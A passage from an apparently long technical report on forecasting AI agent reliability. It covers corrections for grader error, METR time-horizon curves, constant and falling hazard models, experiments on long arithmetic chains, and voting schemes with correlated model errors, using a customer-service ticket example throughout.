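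The formula works best on whole groups of tasks. It gives a rate of 1.02 for a single task with five successes in five runs, and −0.18 for a task with no successes. A Bayesian model avoids these impossible values by restricting $p$ to between 0 and 1 and treating $sp + f(1-p)$ as the chance that the grader marks a run as a success.

The error rates $s$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. Suppose reviewers collect 50 runs that truly succeeded and 20 that truly failed, and find that the grader passed 49 of the successes and 3 of the failures. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

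$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q) + p^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) + (1-p)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(s-f)^2}.$$

Dividing by $(s-f)^2$ increases the uncertainty even when $s$ and $f$ are known exactly, because a grader that makes mistakes provides less information per run. As $f$ approaches $s$, the results reveal almost nothing about the agent, as with the original ComtradeBench grader and its invented records. For the company's three possible mixes of tickets, the correction has these effects:

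| Routine / exceptions | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Original uncertainty | Corrected uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 870 | 867 | 40 | 54 |
| 60% / 40% | 680 | 639 | 58 | 80 |
| 40% / 60% | 553 | 486 | 79 | 108 |

In the two-loop simulation, the outer loop should draw new values of $s$ and $f$ each time it draws new tasks. Even with unlimited benchmark tasks, the grader's error rates would still contribute about 24 tickets of uncertainty when 90% of tickets are routine. Most of that comes from $s$, even though the reviewers checked more successes than failures, because the formula weights the uncertainty in $s$ by the success rate. For an agent that usually succeeds, it is therefore most useful to check more runs that truly succeeded.

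Reviewers usually don't know the true outcomes in advance, so it is often easier to sample from the runs that the grader passed and from those that it failed. If a share $a$ of the passed runs and a share $b$ of the failed runs are true successes, then

$$p = qa + (1-q)b.$$

This doesn't require $s$ and $f$, but $a$ and $b$ depend on how often the agent succeeds, so they carry over less well to a different agent or mix of tasks. In Li and colleagues' check on simulated customers, which sampled in this way, one reviewer confirmed the language models' "unsupported" label for 32 of 60 flagged statements, or 53% (95% interval 41% to 65%). The two reviewers disagreed on 6 of the 120 statements they checked, so human labels aren't a perfect reference either.

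All these calculations assume that grading errors are independent. A faulty grader can affect every run of its task, so the checks should cover as many tasks as possible. Even independent errors can badly distort pass^k. If an agent always succeeds and the grader wrongly fails 2% of its runs, the measured success rate is 98% but the measured pass^20 is 67%. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. A 1% rate of such errors would reduce a perfect pass^20 to 82%. Before using a pass^k figure to forecast how often a repeated request will succeed, an analyst should therefore look at single failures on tasks where every other run succeeded.

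## Predicting success on longer tasks: reanalyses and experiments

Suppose all ten of the company's benchmark tasks take an employee less than half an hour, and the manager now wants the agent to handle disputed bills that take two hours. The log has no tasks that long. But if the agent's success rate falls in a regular way as tasks get longer, the company could fit a curve to its existing results and use it to estimate the rate for longer tasks.

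The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used it to define an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with 50% probability. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

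### From human time to a success rate

METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent several times on each task and fits the curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. This is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the time divides the odds of success by the same factor, $2^\beta$. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR explains that tasks from a large family get less weight, so that twenty similar tasks count about as much as four or five unrelated ones. Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

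$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the company's agent had a 50% horizon of 40 minutes and $\beta = 1$, its 80% horizon would be 10 minutes, and it would succeed on a quarter of two-hour bills.

A simulation could draw the time a person takes on each ticket from past records and use $p(t)$ as the success rate. It shouldn't use METR's curve for customer service, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. The company would need to time people on its own tasks and fit its own curve, and ten tasks are very few for fitting one.

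Human time may also be a poor guide to the agent's chances. METR mentions a set of paid freelance programming tasks on which a task's price, a rough measure of the hours it takes, didn't correlate with success. In the running example, an unusual refund might take an employee the same ten minutes as a change of address, but the agent fails the refund far more often, so a curve that ignored the kind of ticket would predict the wrong success rate for both.

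Task times must also be measured the same way for old and new tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, but the company's records probably show how long experienced staff take. If an experienced employee settles a bill in one hour and a newcomer needs two, reading the example curve at one hour instead of two gives a success rate of 40% instead of 25%. A long session also isn't always a long task. METR would count a hundred separate five-minute tickets as a five-minute task done a hundred times.

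### How far METR's data reach

Most of the reanalyses use METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite from January 2026, which has 228 tasks. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and by May METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Shorter measurements also have wide error bars. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

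*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated these measurements for METR. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't find any of the results useful. A curve fitted to automatically graded tasks could therefore greatly overestimate success at a job like writing a sensitive reply to a complaint.

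METR's March note tests how much the results depend on modelling choices, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
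| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving the model more successes in the second row shortens its 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there weigh heavily in the fit and make the curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. Without the short failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours. The same note describes a mistake in METR's earlier software that also made the curves too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter.

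The adjustment for errors in the human times uses SIMEX. The analyst adds more random error to the times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. METR estimates that four in five single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. But METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in those horizons from zero to 60%.

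These changes affect success rates less than they affect the horizon. Combined with the 80% horizons that METR reports for the same fits, the first and last rows of the table imply success rates of about 66% and 56% on a four-hour task, and 50% and 34% on a 12-hour task. The four-hour estimates are more reliable because METR has more tasks near that length.

Another possible correction is to account for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that this raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. A simulation doesn't need the doubling time, but it may escape some of the consistent error. If every recorded time is twice the true one,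 $t$ and $h$ both double, so $p(t)$ is unchanged. The error matters when the company times its new tickets differently from its benchmark tasks.

### Constant and falling hazards

METR's curve describes how success changes with length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. In his model, a run that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. This chance is the hazard. If a long task is a chain of short ones and any failure ruins the whole, a constant hazard gives

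$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.322$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise.

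Human results fit this model badly. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction at 12 hours as 6.25%, but he halved the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. The correct figure is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, so the model underestimates human success by much more than Ord reports. He points out that the human data combine people of different abilities, which could make success fall more slowly than the model predicts.

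He withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

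The three curves give similar success rates near the horizon and very different ones far from it. These are the rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 minutes:

| Curve | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 98.3% | 84% | 50% | 13% | 0.02% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 97.6% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 92.7% | 74% | 50% | 26% | 5% |

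METR's curve and the Weibull curve would give the company almost the same forecast for two-hour bills, but for a thousand one-minute tickets, it would expect 24 failures with the first and 73 with the second. The data don't strongly favour either curve. Ord reports that METR's fits slightly better, although he finds the Weibull more plausible in advance. He also reports that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. To predict failures on short routine tickets, it is much safer to test the agent on such tickets than to extrapolate from either curve.

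### Relaxing the straight line

METR's formula assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting one flexible curve (a spline) relating human time to difficulty for all 26 AI systems in METR's data. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

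Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both were more accurate than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fitted curves were nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the spline makes little difference to forecasts for a current model on software tasks.

It could matter more to the company, since most of its tickets probably take between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty were also flat in that range for customer service, a straight line would predict a decline in success between 5-minute and 25-minute tickets that doesn't exist. The company can find this out only by testing enough tasks across the range. Sharing one shape between agents helps because each agent then needs fewer parameters. METR had tried a separate spline for each agent and found no improvement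 over its simpler curve.

The pattern may not continue beyond the longest tested tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could become flat or steep again after 30 hours. Similarly, a company whose benchmark has no tickets over half an hour can't be sure the pattern holds at two hours. Adding even a few two-hour tickets would be better than refining the curve for shorter ones.

### Tasks of the same length

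A 50% success rate at some task length could mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. METR finds something in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

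If the mixed tasks average 50%, two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time, and a single retry raises the success rate to only about 58%. A simulation with retries should therefore still draw one success rate per ticket, but from a Beta distribution with mean $p(t)$. A strength of $\nu = 0.5$ reproduces the GPT-5 pattern.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across the whole data set. If runs were independent given the task's length, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Their second model therefore gives each task its own difficulty, as in the item-response models described earlier, and adds a beta-binomial term because a task may be unusually easy or hard for a particular agent.

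The spread in difficulty also makes the 80% horizon longer for a typical task than for a randomly chosen one. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a typical ten-minute task, and that a third of ten-minute tasks are typical, a third easier and a third harder. If it succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks, and the harder ones differ from typical by the same amount on the logistic scale, it succeeds on 45% of the harder ones. The average is 78%, so ten minutes would be within the 80% horizon for a typical task but not for a randomly chosen one. The 50% horizon is the same under both definitions, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

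Jonas Moss raised this problem in a reanalysis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that his reanalysis moved the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude. A statistician who works with METR replied that the average is the right target, but that his own, similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's average horizons were much shorter than METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make the average look worse than it is.

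A simulation that draws tickets at random needs the average success rate at each task length. METR's curve roughly provides this because it is fitted to easy and hard tasks together. An analyst whose model gives tasks of the same length different difficulties has to average the predicted success rates over those difficulties.

### A falling curve with constant hazards

For tickets that an agent handles in one go, the company needs only the average success rate at each length. If the workflow hands work from one agent to another or restarts it after a failure, the forecast also depends on when in a task the failures happen. The falling hazard in Ord's revision could mean that an agent is less likely to fail once it is halfway through a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

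Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour of human time, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. These chances never change during a task. The average success rates are

$$S(t) = \tfrac12(0.9^t) + \tfrac12(0.3^t),$$

which gives 60% for one-hour tasks, 45% for two hours, 38% for three and 33% for four. Someone who reads this as the progress of a single kind of task would conclude that the chance of failure is 40% in the first hour, 25% in the second, 16% in the third and 12% in the fourth. In fact no task becomes safer. The successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from easy ones.

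Imagine a three-hour task in a company where this explanation is correct, and in another where all tasks are alike and the hazard falls as a run goes on. Suppose also that the lower hazard depends on what the agent has learned during its run, so that a new agent starts again at the higher hazard. Both companies would measure the same curve, but some workflow rules would have different results:

| What happens | Easy and hard tasks | Falling hazard |
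|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the task | 38% succeed | 38% succeed |
| It is correct after one hour and continues | 63% | 63% |
| It is correct after one hour and a new agent takes over | 63% | 45% |
| It fails in the first hour and starts again | 11% | 38% |

The last row differs most because a failure in the first hour is evidence that the task is hard. In the mixture, seven in eight tasks that fail that early are hard. A simulation that assumes a falling hazard would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of restarting.

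Ord mentioned the effect of mixing tasks in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that mixing tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce any curve of METR's form with $\beta$ no greater than 1, and any Weibull curve with a shape no greater than 1. Tasks whose hazard rises as they go on can also produce either kind of curve, if they differ enough in difficulty. The condition on $\beta$ holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In data that Zhao simulated with a constant hazard in every task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord.

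### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps to separate these explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. Zhao's model gives each task a multiplier $Z$, which is high for hard tasks, and a hazard that follows a Weibull shape $k$ within the task. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ is a time scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is $p^2$, which doubles the exponent. Since $2(t/s)^k = (2^{1/k}t/s)^k$, making the task $2^{1/k}$ times as long has exactly the same effect. Averaging over all tasks gives

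$$\text{pass\^{}}2(t) = S(2^{1/k}t).$$

On a graph with $\log_2 t$ on the horizontal axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chance of two successes at one hour is $\tfrac12(0.81+0.09)$, or 45%, the same as the chance of one success at two hours. If all tasks were alike, the chance of two successes at one hour would be $0.6^2$, or 36%, which the single-run curve reaches only at about 3 hours 20 minutes. That larger shift would correctly indicate a falling hazard.

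A rising hazard gives a shift of less than one doubling. This is because, for a given single-run curve, a steeper rise within each task requires larger differences between tasks, and those differences make repeated runs agree more often.

Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs. For ten leading models in the newer release, the estimates of $1/k$ are between 0.36 and 0.74, and nine of the ten 95% intervals are entirely below 1. Values below 1 mean a rising hazard under the statistical model. Across many versions of the analysis, none of the intervals that Zhao counts as evidence is entirely above 1, so the repeated runs do not support the idea that hazards fall.

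The figure of nine in ten overstates the evidence for a rising hazard. If a server fault ruins several runs that started together, their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the method underestimates $1/k$. Comparing only runs from different batches leaves five of the ten models with enough data, and three of those have intervals below 1. In the older release, all five leading models do. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten intervals in the newer release was entirely below 1.

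The shift can be useful even when it is unclear how the hazard behaves. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 imply that two runs at its 50% horizon both succeed about 44% of the time, close to the 42% implied by METR's description of tasks that an agent always, never or sometimes completes. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the same data, in which the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. If the ratio held for the company's agent, its 40-minute horizon would shrink to about 17 minutes for customers who need the same request to work four times in a row.

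### When the first steps get harder

Reading $k$ as a change in hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as the same hour would be as a task of its own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could fail if longer tasks come with longer documents, or if an agent works differently when it has a lot to do.

Results recorded only at the end of a task usually can't show whether the assumption holds. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. The final scores would be the same whether 80% or only 60% of the two-hour runs were still correct after an hour. A higher success rate on longer tasks would contradict the assumption, but the usual decline can occur whether or not the assumption is true.

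Zhao tested the assumption directly with chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt contains a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare the same steps at both lengths.

In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length and 573 of 800 at the longer one. The gap is 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 20.1. Accuracy on those 24 steps was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and the same for 18. Further tests on new chains gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points.

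A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had almost no trouble with short chains, so Zhao compared chains of 48 and 96 steps. The model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer chains. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, the model gave no readable answer, and Zhao counted these as failures. Counting all 69 as correct on the first 48 steps would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

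For Qwen3-8B with its recommended settings, the extra errors in the longer task came late in the steps that both tasks shared. The first six steps were no harder in the longer task. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed on those steps when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra errors were more spread out.

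### Longer inputs

A 48-step task differs from a 24-step task in two ways. The model has to produce more results, and it has longer lists to read. Zhao separated these by giving the model lists of 48 numbers and asking for only the first 24 results. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so Zhao measured the effect of that sentence too. The gaps divide as follows, in percentage points:

| Cause | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
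|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists were the largest cause of errors for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than the long documents in which models are known to lose track of details. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the errors may come from the longer reasoning as well as from finding the right number in a longer list. For gpt-oss-20b, asking for more results also had a clear effect.

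Splitting the task shortens the input. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell to about the level of a 24-step task. That correct result was known in advance, but in deployment someone or something would have to check the intermediate result, and a wrong one would make every later step wrong.

The experiments also show that success on short tasks can be a poor predictor of success on long ones. Squaring the 24-step success rate from the first experiment gives 76% for 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the 48-step runs were correct to the end. This is partly because the first half of a 48-step run was harder than a 24-step run, and partly because the second half was harder still. In every experiment, at least some chains had a higher hazard in their second half, which is the opposite of what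 Ord inferred from METR's curve.

The task is very different from customer service. It has no tools or customers, every error carries forward, and both models are fairly small. Nobody has yet shown how its steps compare with hours of human work, so a simulation couldn't use the 15.5 and 31.5 points as corrections for real tickets. But they do show that the prefix assumption can fail by a large amount. It could easily fail for disputed bills, which probably arrive with a longer email history than simple ones. The hazard would then appear to rise in METR's data even if it were constant within each task, because longer tasks would be harder from the start.

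### Testing tickets at two lengths

If the agent will handle each two-hour bill in a single run, the company can avoid most of these questions by testing the agent on some two-hour bills and recording whether it succeeds. That forecast doesn't depend on why success rates fall as tasks get longer.

A workflow that splits bills needs results from partway through the task. Suppose the agent first has to find the disputed charge and then correct the account. The company could test the first step both as a separate task and as the start of the full task, using the same customer and records. A grader could check the identified charge in both versions. If the agent finds the charge less often in the full task, the simulation should use a different rate for each version.

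In Zhao's first experiment, the gap had a standard deviation of about 24 points across chains. If the gap varies as much across bills, a test with only 20 bills and eight runs of each version would have a standard error of about 5 points, enough to detect a gap of 15 in most cases. The company should also test the second part with some of the agent's own intermediate results, including wrong ones, because a test that always starts from the correct charge would make splitting look better than it is.

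## Building a workflow's reliability from measured parts

Once the company has measured how often the agent finds a disputed charge and how often it then corrects the account, it can multiply the two rates to get the success rate for whole bills. If the agent finds the right charge on 90% of bills and corrects the account on 80% of those, it completes 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all bills. This result is exact because the 80% covers only bills on which the first step succeeded. If the company had instead tested the second step on a random set of bills, multiplying the rates would be exact only if success at one step were unrelated to success at the other.

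The assumption that steps fail independently can be badly wrong. Suppose a workflow has ten steps. Half of all bills are easy and succeed at every step, and the other half are hard and have an 80% chance of success at each step. Testing each step separately would give a 90% success rate at each one, and multiplying those rates gives a predicted success rate of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, for the whole workflow. The true rate is the average of 100% and $0.8^{10}$, which is 55%.

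Real workflows also include votes, returns to earlier steps and handoffs to people. Four recent studies calculate system-level figures for such workflows from measured rates, and each relies on some assumption about failures that happen together.

### A million moves in a row

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-level success rates to plan a very long run. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move. Each call gives the model the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position.

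If each call is right with probability $p$, all $s$ moves are right with probability $p^s$. With one error in a thousand calls, the chance of a perfect run would be less than one in $10^{455}$. MAKER therefore samples answers for each move until one leads every other by $k$ votes.

The formula for this vote assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The original sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable as the swapped one. That ratio is the same for every such sequence, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins:

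$$p_{\text{move}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad p_{\text{run}} = (p_{\text{move}})^s.$$

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect run:

| Errors per call | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77% | 99.99% |
| 0.10% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 0.18% | 3% | 99.4% |

Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate by running models on a random sample of moves. Such an estimate is uncertain, and ten errors in 10,000 calls would be compatible with every row of the table. This uncertainty would make the forecast almost useless with a lead of two votes, but it hardly matters with a lead of three. They chose a lead of three, the smallest that gave their preferred model, GPT-4.1 mini, at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows slowly with the number of moves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a puzzle with a thousand times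 as many moves would need a lead of four.

They then ran the whole puzzle once, and MAKER solved it without an error. Unlike most checks in this literature, this one tested a forecast made in advance. But a single success rules out only success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level. The voting record is better evidence, because after the first three rounds the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

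The weakest assumption is that repeated answers to the same move fail independently. In a test, the model answered each of 10,000 moves twice and got none wrong both times. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand calls, the expected number of double errors would be 0.01, so finding none was likely whether or not errors are independent. By the $3/n$ rule, the result is also compatible with double errors on 3 moves in 10,000, or more than 300 moves in the whole puzzle.

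In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these double errors. One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. It chose the same wrong move each time but gave different resulting positions, so the answers counted as two separate candidates in the vote.

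One hard move can matter more than the average error rate. If the model got a particular move right only 60% of the time, and its wrong answers were all the same, voting until one answer led by three would pick the right answer 77% of the time. The chance of a perfect run could then be no higher than 77%. If the model got the move right less than half the time, requiring a larger lead would make the right answer even less likely to win.

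The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The correct move can be calculated at every step, so the step-level success rate is easy to measure, and answers can be compared by exact match. Each call needs only the current position, which avoids the growing inputs that caused extra errors in the earlier arithmetic experiments. The error rate also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Disputed bills have none of these advantages. Two good replies to a customer may share hardly any words, and a later step may require the agent to reread a long email history.

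### Voting with the same model

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar voting design and justifies independence by giving each call a different random seed. Different seeds vary the model's answers, but every call faces the same task, so the calls can still fail together. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing on every ticket, a majority of five independent votes fails about 0.1% of the time. But if it always fails on 5% of tickets and never on the rest, the majority still fails 5% of the time.

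*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the limit for a large number of votes from one model. The success rate approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. For the ten tasks in the running example, assuming that wrong runs agree with each other, voting would have this effect:

| Votes per ticket | One success rate for all tasks | Each task's observed rate |
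|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

The last figure is 70% because the agent succeeded more than half the time on seven of the ten tasks. A simulation that used the average success rate for every vote would therefore predict a large benefit that the company would never get from voting.

### Voting with different models

Using several models should help if they fail on different tasks, but models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors,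 so replacing the weaker voters with better ones may not solve the problem.

Voting can still be worthwhile when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

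If the programs had failed independently, the average number of failures would have been below one. Most combinations of three programs had no failures, but the remaining 32% averaged about 416, slightly more than a single program. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A company with an ambiguous refund policy could have the same problem however many models it uses.

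### Three models and nine substances

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a voting system's failure rate from the failures of its members. In their test on nine substances, described earlier, the system keeps each hazard statement that a majority of the three models report. If the voting software fails with probability $\theta_V$, the system fails either because the software fails or because it works and at least two models are wrong:

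$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two models fail. If the models fail independently with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

$$\Phi = ab + ac + bc - 2abc.$$

The last term is needed because each of the first three counts the case where all models fail. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The formula gives $\Phi = 0.101 \times 0.429$, or 4.3%. If we assume that 80% of demands have several statements and that $\theta_V$ is 0.1%, the system would fail on 3.6% of demands.

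That is the lower end of the predicted range. The rest of the range comes from HIP-LLM's set of priors. As noted earlier, the predicted range is much wider when each substance counts as one observation. The other ranges widen too:

| System | Failure rate, by call | Failure rate, by substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
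| Vote, fitted to its own outcomes | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2%, or 11.6% to 40.1% |

The bottom right cell has two ranges because the vote failed on acetone in one run out of ten. The first range counts a substance as a failure only if most of its runs failed. The second does so if any run failed, so that one failed run raises the lower limit from 0.4% to 11.6%.

The wider ranges are more credible, because Qwen failed all ten runs on three substances and none on the others.

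The analysis by call suggests that the best model alone may be better than the vote, because the two weaker models can outvote it. Assuming the other two fail at their observed rates and the voting software never fails, voting would help only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 8% of the harder substances. A company that already has one very good model should compare any vote with that model alone.

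### Failures with a shared cause

The three models had the same prompt and the same page images, so a badly rendered page could defeat all of them. Tunctürk and colleagues allow for this with a method from safety engineering called the beta-factor model. A fraction $\gamma$ of the best model's failures comes from a cause that makes every model fail. If the best model's failure rate is $\theta^{\min}$, the shared cause has probability

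$$\theta^c = \gamma\,\theta^{\min}.$$

A model with total failure rate $\theta_a$ fails either from the shared cause or, if that is absent, for its own reasons, with probability $\theta_a^i$. So $\theta_a = \theta^c + (1-\theta^c)\theta_a^i$, which gives

$$\theta_a^i = \frac{\theta_a-\theta^c}{1-\theta^c}, \qquad \Phi = \theta^c + (1-\theta^c)\,\Phi^i,$$

where $\Phi^i$ is the earlier formula applied to the models' own failures.

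The main results use $\gamma = 0$. Raising it to 1 increases the upper limit of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, while raising the voting software's failure rate from 0.1% to 5% moves the whole range to between 8.3% and 10.8%. Changing $\gamma$ has little effect because the shared cause can't be more common than the best model's failures, and the best model almost never failed. The method can't represent the two weaker models failing together while the best one succeeds, so this result doesn't show that correlation between the models hardly matters.

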